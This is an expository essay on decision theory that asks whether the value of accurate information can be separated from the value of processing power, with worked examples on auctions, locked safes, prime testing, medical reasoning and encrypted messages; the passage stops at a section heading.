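# Whether the value of accurate information can be separated from the value of processing power in a superintelligent agent

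## The two values and a test for separating them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. It can make better decisions by gaining information, such as a competitor's price, or by gaining processing power, which lets it reason for longer or with better methods about what it already knows. Processing power here includes both computing resources and the quality of the algorithms and models the agent runs on them.

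Accurate information and processing power both matter in discussions of superintelligent agents, meaning agents that greatly exceed the best human thinkers in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that agents with very different final goals would still tend to want better cognition and, for similar reasons, many kinds of information. That leaves open whether we can state the value of one without mentioning the other, and we need definitions to answer that.

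### What a piece of information is worth

In a 1966 paper, Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, put a price on information. His example is a firm bidding for a building contract in a sealed auction, where the lowest bid wins. The firm does not know its competitors' lowest bid, and Howard asks how much it should pay to find out.

Suppose the job will cost the firm 60, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be 80 or 120. If the firm bids just under 80, it always wins and makes 20. If it bids just under 120, it wins half the time and makes 60 when it does, for an average of 30. So a firm that knows nothing more bids just under 120. If it learns the rival's price beforehand, it can bid just under that price and always win, making 20 half the time and 60 the other half, for an average of 40. The information is worth 40 − 30 = 10, so a firm that cares only about its average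 profit should pay up to 10 for it.

The value of information is the expected utility of the best choice made with the information, minus the expected utility of the best choice made without it. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the outcomes are. The agent calculates this value before it knows what it will learn. In the auction, the value of 10 comes entirely from the case in which the rival bids 80, which happens half the time. The information then leads the firm to change its bid and win a contract worth 20 that it would otherwise have lost. If the rival bids 120, the information doesn't change the firm's bid.

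*The Value of Information and Control*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives a similar example in which an agent with an imperfect weather forecast must decide whether to take an umbrella. The agent's expected utility is 77 with the forecast and would be 91 if it knew the weather for certain, so a better forecast could add at most 14. Information has no value to the agent if it would do the same thing whatever it learned.

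The value of computation is the matching idea for reasoning. It is the increase in the agent's expected utility from being able to reason longer or better about the information it already has, minus any utility lost by doing that reasoning.

### Better signals and bigger signals

The figure of 10 applies only to one firm, with one set of beliefs, in one auction. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describe two other ways to compare signals. One is by how hard they are to produce or process. The other is by a ranking that holds for every decision, which the statistician David Blackwell found in the early 1950s.

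His ranking is based on garbling. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it by adding noise to the other, without looking at the world again. For example, a weather forecast heard over a crackling radio is a garbling of the same forecast heard clearly. Formally, let κ₁ and κ₂ be tables of probabilities that give the chance of each message in each state of the world. Then κ₁ is a garbling of κ₂ if κ₁ = λ·κ₂, where λ is a table of noise probabilities that do not depend on the state.

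Blackwell's theorem links garbling to usefulness, and one direction is easy to prove. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains that an agent with the clear signal can always add the noise itself and then act as it would have acted on the noisy signal, so it never has reason to prefer the noisy one, whatever its goals and prior beliefs. The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if one signal is at least as useful as another for every decision and every prior belief, the other must be a garbling of it. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) proves this using a game in which one player picks the rule for acting on the signal and the other picks the noise.

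This ranking leaves many pairs of signals unordered. Rauh and colleagues describe two signals about a world with two possible states. Each signal always reports one state correctly and misreports the other a tenth of the time, but the two signals misreport different states. Neither is a garbling of the other. Under one payoff table, the first signal yields 1.4 and the second 1.45, but a different table could reverse the order.

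The ranking does allow us to separate the quality of information cleanly from its quantity. Information quantity is the number of observations or bits an agent has, whatever their relevance or accuracy. Information quality is how closely a signal tracks the fact that the decision depends on. Suppose an agent may bet on the toss of one coin. One signal reports how that coin fell, which is one bit, the amount learned from the result of one fair toss. Another signal reports a thousand tosses of other coins. It has a thousand bits but is worth nothing for the bet, because it is pure noise with respect to the coin that matters.

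A signal can carry more information about the relevant state of the world and still be less useful, so even a count of bits about the right subject doesn't measure value. Rauh and colleagues give an example. The world is in state 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. The agent has two actions. One earns a reward of 1 only in state 1, the other earns 1 only in state 2, and neither earns anything in state 0. The agent can look at one of two yes-or-no signals. The standard measure of information is mutual information, which is how much a signal reduces uncertainty about the state. It is about 0.66 bits for the richer signal and 0.31 for the poorer. Yet an agent that makes the best use of the richer signal earns 3/8 on average, while the poorer one would have earned it 1/2. The richer signal is good at identifying state 0, where the agent's choice makes no difference, but it identifies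 state 1 only a third of the time, against two thirds for the poorer signal.

### Free information and the ideal agent

The question of whether an agent should ever turn down information it could get without giving anything up goes back at least to 1931. In a paper that year, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson imagined a card drawn from a full pack and laid face down. The chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. But the card has a mark on its back, and only one in five marked cards is a court card. Each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so why should anyone prefer to act on the second?

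The statistician I. J. Good gave the standard answer in a three-page note in 1967. He proved that an ideal agent's expected utility is never lower if it makes a free observation before choosing than if it chooses straight away. Torsell (2024) sets out the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* and finds a close forerunner in Hosiasson's paper. L. J. Savage had a version in 1954, but Ramsey (1990) had the earliest of the four in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a manuscript from the 1920s published long after his death.

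The auction shows how the proof works. The table gives the firm's profit from each bid at each rival price, multiplied by the one-half chance of that price.

| Firm's bid | Rival bids 80 | Rival bids 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Just under 120 | 0 | 30 |

A firm that learns the rival's price first can pick the best entry in each column and then add them: 10 + 30 = 40. A firm that has to choose first must add up each row and take the better row, which gives 30. Picking before adding can never come out worse than adding before picking. If f(j,k) is the payoff of act j when the observation turns out to be k, weighted by the probability of k, then

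Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k).

The two sides are equal only when a single act is best whatever the agent observes. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, showed that the result also holds when the evidence makes a proposition more or less probable without settling it.

The proof depends on idealized assumptions, which Skyrms lists in *The Value of Knowledge*. The observation must not disturb the thing observed, the way lighting a match to check that it is dry would. The agent must revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule (the probability rule for updating on new evidence), then choose the best act, and it must be sure beforehand that it will do both. A prisoner who expects his captor to tamper with his brain, so that he will believe the opposite of whatever he sees, has good reason not to look.

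The theorem also depends on which theory of rational choice one accepts, and that is disputed. Skyrms points out that it fails for an agent that treats its own choices as evidence about the world. Suppose a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the agent would also take the thousand dollars in plain view. Such an agent would refuse a free look inside the closed box, because it knows that after looking it would take both, whatever it saw, and that would be evidence that the closed box was empty. Bostrom adds that the usual models assume that other agents cannot see into the agent's mind. If they can, they may treat the agent differently because of what it knows. The essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and examines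 the proof's presuppositions. That seems too harsh on Good, whose result is a theorem within Savage's framework, but it is a fair warning against quoting the result without its conditions.

The further idealisation that matters most here is that the ideal agent of classical decision theory immediately sees every logical consequence of what it knows, without using any resources. In a bet on the trillionth decimal digit of pi, for example, the ideal agent already gives the right digit a probability of 1, because the digit follows from the definition of pi. A person without a computer gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1 in 10. Calculating could help the person, but it can never help the ideal agent, which has already reached every conclusion that follows from what it knows. The theory that gives the clearest account of the value of information therefore does so by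 assuming an agent for which the value of computation is always zero.

Part of Good's result still holds without that assumption. Skyrms considers someone who expects no outside evidence and is "just going to think". Suppose this person trusts the process, meaning that, on the supposition that thinking will lead them to give a claim a certain probability, they give it that probability now. Then thinking first is never worse in expectation than choosing at once, provided that thinking takes no time or energy. Real thinking takes both, and a bounded agent (one whose reasoning uses up resources and may stop short of the answer) has to take that into account.

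Blackwell's ranking also depends on the agent being ideal. It holds for every goal and every prior belief, but not for every way of processing information. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) shows that if an agent revises its beliefs by a rule other than Bayes', the ordering by noise in general no longer corresponds to any ordering by usefulness, unless the rule is effectively Bayesian. For example, a one-page summary is a garbling of the thousand-page report behind it, so for an ideal agent the report is at least as good for every decision. But a minister with ten minutes before a meeting should take the summary.

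### The test

So we need a way to let both things vary. Write V(I, C) for the expected utility of an agent with information I and processing power C, and let I′ and C′ stand for better information and greater processing power. The better information is worth V(I′, C) − V(I, C) to the weaker processor and V(I′, C′) − V(I, C′) to the stronger one. Subtract the first difference from the second and the result is the interaction term:

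V(I′, C′) − V(I′, C) − V(I, C′) + V(I, C).

The two values are separable if this term is zero at every level of information and processing power under comparison. The gain from improving one then doesn't depend on the level of the other. If the term is positive, information and processing power are complements, so improving one makes improvements in the other more valuable. If it is negative, they are substitutes, and improving one makes improvements in the other less valuable.

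Here is an example small enough to check by hand. An agent guesses the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a right guess pays 100. It receives a signal that is right with probability q. The signal takes some work to read, and the agent manages to decode it with probability c. When it fails, it flips a coin. Its chance of guessing right is therefore cq + (1 − c)/2, and its expected payoff is

V = 100[0.5 + c(q − 0.5)].

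Here q stands for information quality and c for processing power. Now raise q from 0.6 to 0.9 and c from 0.5 to 1.

| | Weak processor (c = 0.5) | Strong processor (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor signal (q = 0.6) | 55 | 60 |
| Good signal (q = 0.9) | 70 | 90 |

The interaction term is 90 − 70 − 60 + 55 = 15. The better signal is worth 15 to the weak processor and 30 to the strong one, so its value depends on which processor uses it. In this model the interaction term always equals 100 times the rise in q times the rise in c, so it is positive whenever both improve. Even a perfect signal adds nothing if the agent can never decode it (c = 0), and neither does perfect decoding if the signal is no better than a coin toss (q = 0.5).

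The two values can be separated in some cases. For example, an agent might hold two unrelated jobs, one that pays for accurate news reports and one that pays for solving chess problems. Better news sources would raise its income from the first job, faster calculation would raise its income from the second, and neither gain would depend on the other.

The older edition of *The Value of Information and Control* gives an example of a negative term. It pairs information with the power to intervene rather than with processing power, but the arithmetic is the same. An agent has to decide whether to call the fire department when someone may have tampered with the alarm. The ability to control the tampering is worth 1.89 to an agent that cannot observe it but only 0.16 to one that can, because observing it already provides much of the benefit of control. Bostrom describes a similar substitution between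 information and intelligence when he notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence.

The result of the test depends on how performance is measured. In the guessing game, the four payoffs exceed the 50 that pure guessing would bring by 5, 10, 20 and 40. The better signal multiplies this advantage by four with either processor, and the better processor doubles it with either signal. The two contributions therefore separate perfectly if the advantage is measured in ratios or on a logarithmic scale, but not if it is measured in expected utility. In decision theory, we can change the zero point and the unit of a utility scale, but we cannot take logarithms. The permitted changes never turn a positive interaction term into zero or a negative one. An agent deciding what to buy needs to compare differences in expected utility. Error rates and test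 scores are different quantities, so two factors that "simply add up" on one of those scales may still interact in what the agent gains.

### Dividing the gain

An agent that improves both its signal and its processor goes from 55 to 90, a gain of 35. How much of that gain is credited to each depends on which is improved first, and either order gives a correct account. If the signal improves first, it adds 15 and the processor then adds 20, more than half of the gain. If the processor improves first, it adds 5, a seventh of the gain, and the signal then adds 30.

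A rule from the economist Lloyd Shapley divides the credit by averaging each improvement's gain over all possible orders. The signal gets (15 + 30)/2 = 22.5 and the processor gets (20 + 5)/2 = 12.5, which add up to 35. This is the same as giving each improvement the gain it would bring alone, 15 and 5, plus half of the interaction term of 15. The convention is even-handed, and people who must share a joint profit have good reasons to adopt one, but nothing about the agent or the world makes half of the interaction term due to the signal. The figure of 22.5 is also the wrong number for deciding what to pay for the better signal, since an agent with a weak processor should pay up to 15 and an agent with a strong one up to 30.

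### Three questions under one heading

We can define the value of information and the value of processing power separately, which may be what people mean when they ask whether the two can be separated. To define the value of either one, we compare two situations that differ in it while holding the other fixed. We have to state the level at which the other is fixed, but the interaction term doesn't have to be zero. This level is easy to forget in classical theory, which assumes perfect processing power and leaves it out of the notation.

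They may instead be asking whether we can measure the two separately, which is harder because it requires all four cells of the table. Often we observe only two, the agent before and after both its data and its reasoning have improved. An observer who sees 55 turn into 90 cannot tell whether the interaction term was 15, zero or negative. Sometimes an experimenter can fill in the missing cells by giving the same data to a weaker and a stronger system, then giving both better data.

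Or they may be asking which of the two, if improved slightly, would help a very capable agent more. In the guessing game, one more percentage point of signal accuracy is worth c, and one more percentage point of decoding success is worth q − 0.5. An agent with a good signal that it can seldom read (q = 0.9, c = 0.2) gains 0.2 from the first and 0.4 from the second, so it should work on its decoding. An agent that already decodes everything gains 1 from the first and nothing from the second.

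The model implies that a superintelligent agent would care mainly about better information, but this conclusion rests on two questionable assumptions. First, the model caps processing at decoding the signal every time, whereas many real problems may keep rewarding further thought far beyond any human level, and a superintelligent agent's processing power, though very large, is finite. Second, it compares a percentage point of accuracy with a percentage point of decoding as if they were equally hard to gain, which does not hold for an agent that can buy computing time cheaply but must wait years for an experiment. Bostrom thinks that an agent with goals that have no natural limit, and in a position to become the first superintelligence, would place a very high value on improving its own cognition. His claim concerns an agent that is not yet superintelligent, so the same agent could still run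 short of data after becoming superintelligent. How soon that happens depends on how much further reasoning can help with each problem.

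## A locked safe: when a hint saves computation

A hint can be very valuable even if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs about what it wants to know. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) gives the example of a safe that holds a secret number between 1 and 1000. Learning the number is worth $1,000,000 to the agent. The safe's combination has 40 binary digits, so there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible combinations. Someone offers to sell the agent the first 20 digits, and the agent must decide how much to pay for them.

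On the standard calculation, the agent should pay nothing for half of the combination, because learning it leaves the probability of each possible secret at 1 in 1000. Yet most people in this position would pay for the digits, because knowing them cuts the search from 2⁴⁰ combinations to 2²⁰, or about a million.

The right price depends on B, the number of combinations the agent can try. The agent's chance of opening the safe is B/2⁴⁰ without the hint and B/2²⁰ with it, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows these chances multiplied by $1,000,000.

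| Tries (B) | Without the hint | With the hint | Value of the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) | $0.001 | $977 | $977 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | $0.95 | $1,000,000 | $999,999 |
| 2³⁹ (about 550 billion) | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| 2⁴⁰ (every combination) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The hint becomes more valuable as the agent's search power grows, until the agent can try 2²⁰ combinations. Its value then falls, reaching zero for an agent that can try every possible combination. The interaction term is therefore positive when we compare two agents below 2²⁰ tries, where the hint and computing power are complements, and negative when we compare two above it, where they are substitutes.

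Howard's definition of the value of information can also produce these figures if we treat each of the agent's possible acts as a set of combinations to try and limit the size of the sets. Without that limit, the definition gives the standard answer of zero.

Each digit of the hint raises the chance of opening the safe as much as doubling the number of tries. An agent with k digits and B tries has a chance of 2ᵏB/2⁴⁰, up to a maximum of 1, so 20 digits help a weak agent exactly as much as running 2²⁰ times faster. Information can therefore replace speed at a fixed rate, but it also makes speed more valuable. With the 20-digit hint, each extra try is worth about 95 cents until the safe is certain to open, compared with less than a ten-thousandth of a cent without the hint.

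Opening the safe takes physical experiments as well as computation, because nobody can deduce a lock's combination without trying it. At one try per second, 2²⁰ tries take about 12 days and 2⁴⁰ take about 35,000 years. An agent that thought a million times faster than a person but turned the dial no faster would gain almost nothing from its faster thinking. If it had 12 days, it should still pay nearly $1,000,000 for the hint.

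### Paying for thought

Testing whether a number is prime is a cleaner example, because the answer follows from arithmetic alone. In the version that Halpern and colleagues use, an agent sees a number and is asked whether it is prime. A right answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. If the agent has a probability p of being right, answering is worth 2000p − 1000 dollars on average, which beats passing once p is above 0.5005. If thinking took no time or effort, the agent should always work out the answer. But most people would pass if the number were long and they had no computer.

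In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) use harsher payoffs: $2 for a right answer, a loss of $1,000 for a wrong one and $1 for passing. The agent should answer only if it is more than 99.9% sure. A right answer earns just $1 more than passing, so the agent should pass if becoming certain would cost more than $1.

To include such costs, these authors have the agent choose an algorithm instead of an answer. Formally, it chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. Each machine has a complexity on each input, which can stand for its running time, its use of memory or the difficulty of finding it in the first place. The agent's utility depends on both the machine's output and its complexity. The expected utility of a machine M is

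Σ Pr(s, t) · u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t)),

where s is the state of the world, t is the input, O is the machine's output and C is its complexity. The agent picks the machine for which this sum is highest. A quick test that is usually right, with a pass if the test finds nothing, may beat a slow test that is always right.

This raises a puzzle if the agent chooses its machine after seeing the number. One very simple machine prints "prime" and stops, and another prints "not prime" and stops. Both are almost instant and one must be right, so one of them is the best machine available, but the agent doesn't know which.

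Ordinary decision theory cannot represent that kind of ignorance. It has an agent spread its probability over states, which are complete ways the world could be. Since 91 equals 7 × 13, it is composite in every state, so the agent must give "91 is prime" a probability of zero, even though 91 looks prime to many people. To represent an agent that isn't sure, Halpern and colleagues add "impossible" states, in which a false mathematical claim holds. In some of these 91 is prime, and in others a machine stops sooner than it really does, since a machine's running time is also a mathematical fact.

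Halpern and Pass (2011) use these states in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* to define the value of computational information. Such information makes an answer easier to compute without changing what the data already imply. They apply Howard's method to machines instead of acts, comparing the best machine chosen after receiving the information with the best one chosen before. They conclude that the value of computational information is a special case of the value of information.

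They apply the definition to an agent that learns of a fast, fully reliable test for primes below 2⁴⁰. A right answer earns 10 and a pass earns 1. Suppose also that a wrong answer loses 10. If every number below 2⁴⁰ is equally likely to come up, only about one in 27 is prime. An agent that always answers "not prime" then averages about 9.3, so the test adds less than 1. But if half of the numbers that come up are prime, and the agent's own tests rarely determine whether a number is prime, it will mostly pass, and the new test is worth close to 9.

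The claim about a special case is correct, but it depends entirely on the extra states. The framework doesn't limit which falsehoods the agent may consider possible, so the agent could give some probability to a state in which 91 is prime and 7 × 13 is still 91. The framework also takes the agent's probabilities as given, though Halpern and Pass acknowledge that calculating them would itself take computation.

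They also prove a link between computational information and faster hardware. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. For example, the first party can show that a number is the product of two primes while keeping the primes secret. The second party could have generated the messages it receives by itself, given some extra running time. If an agent already knows that the claim is true, what every machine will output, and how long each will take, the conversation is never worth more to that agent than a suitably faster computer.

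When thinking takes effort, it can also be rational to ignore evidence. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a hidden digit is 0 or 1, and can read a series of signals that are each right more than half the time. Reading each signal takes a little effort. Eventually the next signal is worth less than the effort of reading it, so the agent stops. Two people who start with different leanings can be offered the same signals and reach opposite conclusions, because one became confident and stopped reading before the contrary evidence arrived. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that observing evidence takes no effort.

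### Thinking as a source of evidence

The idea of valuing thought this way dates from the 1960s. Matheson (1968), in *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, used a bidding problem to compare several ways of preparing for a decision. One was clairvoyance, decision analysts' term for learning an uncertain quantity for certain. The others were complete analysis, numerical analysis and Monte Carlo analysis, which estimates an answer from many random simulations. Matheson valued each procedure by how much it would improve the decision, so a decision-maker could choose between spending the same budget on an outside fact or a long calculation.

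In the same year, I. J. Good independently proposed using this idea to control search in chess, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012). Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thought alone. A chess player might give White a 60% chance of winning, then think for ten minutes and find a forced checkmate. The player has seen nothing new on the board, since the checkmate already followed from the position and the rules.

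In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz proposed that a computer should weigh the benefit of further reasoning against the harm of delay. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applied this to a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who starts to have trouble breathing. She needs a mechanical ventilator at once if her lungs are failing, but if they aren't, using one could lead to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. A computer can calculate the probability of respiratory failure from her symptoms, but every minute of calculation delays treatment.

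The calculation used a network of 37 linked medical variables, and one way of splitting it up gave 144 smaller problems. At 12 seconds each, solving them all would take nearly half an hour. As the computer worked through them, the range in which the final probability could lie halved about every 36 seconds. But the doctor only needs to know whether the probability is above the level at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Once the whole range lies on one side of that level, further calculation can't change the decision and has no value. Horvitz and colleagues found that this could happen well before the calculation finished.

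Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the value of computation the form that later researchers have mostly used. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition. If an agent with beliefs b is considering a computation c, then

VOC(c, b) = expected improvement in the decision − cost of computing.

Both terms assume that after performing c, the agent keeps computing in the best way and then acts. The agent should perform the computation with the highest value, and act as soon as no computation has a positive value. In the prime-number game with a $2 prize, knowing the answer for certain is worth $1 more than passing, so a test that costs 40 cents has a value of 60 cents and one that costs $3 has a value of −$2. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same approach to language models.

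Hay and colleagues connect this value to Howard's. They study an agent that runs simulations to find out which of several options is best, at a fixed cost per simulation. The average number of simulations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by that cost. If certainty about the options would be worth $10 and each simulation costs one cent, the agent should run at most 1,000 on average. In a particular case it may run many more, because a series of evenly balanced results can keep it undecided.

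All these methods need probabilities for claims that the agent has not yet proved or refuted. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, produces them by treating probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical claim has a contract that pays $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 0.1. As the market runs, a separate process keeps proving new theorems. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

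For example, suppose no efficient strategy predicts distant digits of pi better than chance. If the market price of "this digit is a 7" stayed at 20 cents for digit after digit, a trader could make money by selling those contracts, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. Logical induction still uses impossible states, because it values the traders' holdings in every state that the proofs so far haven't ruled out. But new proofs keep removing such states, which constrains them in a way that Halpern and Pass's framework does not. The guarantees concern the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

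### What computation cannot settle

If we can value thinking in the same way as evidence, an agent can treat computation as another source of information when allocating resources. It can compare a day of calculation with a day of collecting data and choose whichever improves its decision more for the resources it uses. But an observation can settle facts that no computation on existing data can.

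The patient in intensive care shows the difference. Suppose leaving respiratory failure untreated loses 60 units of utility, and using the ventilator needlessly loses 40. The doctor should treat if the probability of failure is above 0.4. The computer hasn't finished calculating that probability, and is equally likely to arrive at 0.1 or 0.5. The average is 0.3, so a doctor who acts now should withhold treatment, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 60 = 18.

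If the computer could finish instantly, the doctor would withhold treatment at a probability of 0.1, for an expected loss of 6, and treat at 0.5, for an expected loss of 20. The average is 13, so completing the calculation is worth 18 − 13 = 5. A test that revealed the patient's true condition would remove the whole loss, so it would be worth 18. No amount of reasoning about the recorded symptoms could remove the remaining 13, because those symptoms only support a probability of 0.1 or 0.5 and can't identify which patients are in failure.

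Completing every possible calculation would make a bounded agent as good as an ideal agent with the same data. Only new data could improve it further. In the prime-number game, new data would then add nothing, because an ideal agent already knows the answer. In the hospital, most of the possible gain requires new data. The test would also make the calculation worthless, so the test and the calculation are substitutes here, with an interaction term of −5.

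Hay and colleagues point out another difference between thinking and observing. The effort needed to simulate an action usually doesn't depend on how good the action is, whereas trying it out has real consequences. A chess player can examine a terrible move as easily as a good one, and it does no harm unless the player makes it.

### Deciding what to think about

One objection to all of this is that it leads to a regress. Working out the value of each computation before performing it takes computing too. The agent should then ask whether that extra computing is worthwhile, which takes still more, and so on without end.

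Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, cites a proof of this for a general class of problems. Halpern and Pass leave the regress of computing what to compute out of their model of games. They assume that players already know which machine is best, and they don't count the computation needed to find out.

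One reply is that a rough estimate is enough. Sezener compares the problem to adjusting the numbers inside a neural network to improve its performance. Random changes take little computation but work badly. Newton's method finds a much better change at each step but takes a lot of computation. A method that takes many imperfect steps, each requiring less computation than a step of Newton's method, often does better than either. Similarly, deciding what to think about with a little thought can work better than deciding with none or with a perfect analysis.

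In *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement*, Horsch and Poole (1999) used 100 small, randomly generated decision problems to fit a simple formula that predicts how good the best solution to a problem will be. They then applied it to 16 much larger problems about finding a way through a maze, where using it took almost no computation. For the two problems whose best possible score was known to be 1, the formula first predicted about 0.33. After 30 rounds of improving the solution, it predicted 1.07 and 1.08, both above the maximum. Estimates this crude can still help an agent decide whether to keep improving its solution, but they can also mislead it.

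Estimating the value of one step at a time causes a more systematic error. Suppose the right choice depends on whether two hidden coins match. Looking at one coin doesn't reveal whether they match, so an agent that considers only the gain from the next look will never look at either. Hay and colleagues prove that if this short-sighted rule favours another computation, the best policy does too. The reverse doesn't hold, so the short-sighted agent tends to stop too early.

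Another reply is to do the computationally demanding analysis beforehand. Horvitz and colleagues suggest that a computer could use its idle time to study how quickly its methods narrow down an answer on typical cases. In an emergency, it can then look up a figure such as the 36-second halving time instead of working it out while the patient waits.

Russell and Subramanian go further and require the agent's program to be optimal. They call an agent bounded optimal if it runs the best program that its machine can run in a given environment. The program may include some reasoning about what to compute, but only as much as improves its overall performance. Finding this program may be very hard, but which program is best doesn't depend on whether anyone has found it, so the definition involves no regress.

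This also gives a precise meaning to V(I, C), the expected utility of an agent with information I and processing power C. It is the expected utility of the best program that a machine of power C can run on information I. The definition has to cover a range of problems, because for a single number the best program just prints the right answer, and neither a hint nor a faster machine could improve on it. Over all numbers below 2⁴⁰, a program that always prints the same answer will sometimes be wrong, so hints and speed can matter.

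An agent deciding what to pay for a hint may be unable to find the best program with or without the hint. For the safe, it can compare the two cases with a couple of divisions. In harder problems it has to rely on estimates like Horsch and Poole's, so it may pay too much or too little.

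## Encrypted text and self-taught Go: information that depends on the observer

Unlike half of a safe's combination, which is valuable because it saves an agent work, an encrypted message has no value until the agent has done some work. Suppose an army has four equally likely plans, and a general sends a letter of several pages that names one of them, encrypted with a secret 128-bit key. An eavesdropper copies the encrypted letter and knows the encryption method, but not the key.

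The eavesdropper could try every key. Almost certainly, only one would turn the text into readable sentences, so the encrypted letter already contains enough information to identify the army's plan. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, and trying them all would take about eleven trillion years at a billion billion keys per second.

### What Shannon's measure leaves out

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured information in a way that takes no account of this difficulty. His measure starts from entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about something. If the possible values of Y have probabilities p, then

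H(Y) = Σ p · log₂(1/p).

Four equally likely plans have an entropy of 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. Mutual information is the entropy that a signal X removes on average:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains after seeing X. The readable letter leaves no uncertainty about the plan, so it carries 2 − 0 = 2 bits. So does the encrypted letter, because only one plan is compatible with it.

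By the data processing inequality, processing a signal X cannot increase the information it carries about Y. If t is any procedure that takes X as its input, then I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y). The processed signal is a garbling of the original in Blackwell's sense, so decrypting the letter adds no information by Shannon's measure.

The measure does identify messages that no amount of computing could read. If the general uses a one-time pad, which is a fresh random key as long as the letter, then every possible letter of that length has a key that would produce it from the encrypted text, and all of those keys are equally likely. The encrypted text therefore carries 0 bits about the plan. A 128-bit key also keeps the eavesdropper from learning anything, but an agent with unlimited computing could break it.

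### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information for a particular kind of observer. The observer can use any predictor from a family 𝒱, such as all linear formulas or all neural networks of a certain size. A predictor takes an input and gives each possible answer a probability. Its loss is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that it gave to the right answer. Let H_𝒱(Y|X) be the lowest average loss that the family can achieve with the input X, and H_𝒱(Y|∅) the lowest it can achieve with no input. The usable information is the difference:

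I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y|∅) − H_𝒱(Y|X).

If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, 𝒱-information equals mutual information. 𝒱-information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require 𝒱 to include predictors that ignore the input.

For example, suppose a message consists of two symbols, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The army will attack if the symbols match and wait if they differ. An observer whose predictors can read only one symbol learns nothing, because either symbol alone leaves the chance of an attack at one half. Its best average loss is 1 bit with or without the message, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0. For an observer that can read both symbols, the message reduces the best average loss from 1 bit to 0, so the usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If someone compares the symbols and replaces them with a single symbol that means "attack" or "wait", the usable information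 for the weaker observer rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

The table shows what each observer earns on average if a right guess about the attack pays 100.

| | Reads one symbol | Reads both symbols |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 50 | 50 |
| Two-symbol message | 50 | 100 |
| Single-symbol message | 100 | 100 |

The two-symbol message is worth nothing to the weaker observer and 50 to the stronger one, so the message and processing power are complements, with an interaction term of 50. Replacing that message with the single symbol is worth 50 to the weaker observer and nothing to the stronger one, so the replacement and processing power are substitutes, with an interaction term of −50. Going from no message to the single symbol is worth 50 to both observers, so the value of the information is separable from the value of processing power. The underlying fact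 is the same in all three cases, so the result of the test depends on the form in which the observers receive it.

Usable information also depends on direction, whereas mutual information is the same from X to Y as from Y to X. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is very hard. For an observer with limited computing power, the primes therefore carry far more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes.

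Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, estimated the usable information in more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They had an AI model decide which products to select, then trained one language model to predict those decisions from the listings and another to predict them without seeing the listings, and compared the losses. After ChatGPT's release, the usable information in the listings rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest rise possible. A study with human participants found little or no change in how informative the listings were to people. The two results are not perfectly comparable, because the first concerns an AI model's decisions and the second concerns human decisions. Still, they suggest that text can become more informative to one kind of reader without becoming more informative to another.

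A poorly chosen 𝒱 can overstate how much information the eavesdropper can use. Suppose the general uses the same key for years, and 𝒱 contains every program that runs quickly. One of those programs has the key written into it and decrypts the letters at once. The encrypted letters would then count as fully usable, even though the eavesdropper has no way to find that program. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the criticism more generally, pointing out that 𝒱 limits the computing needed to make a prediction but not the computing needed to find a good predictor.

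### Whether computing creates information

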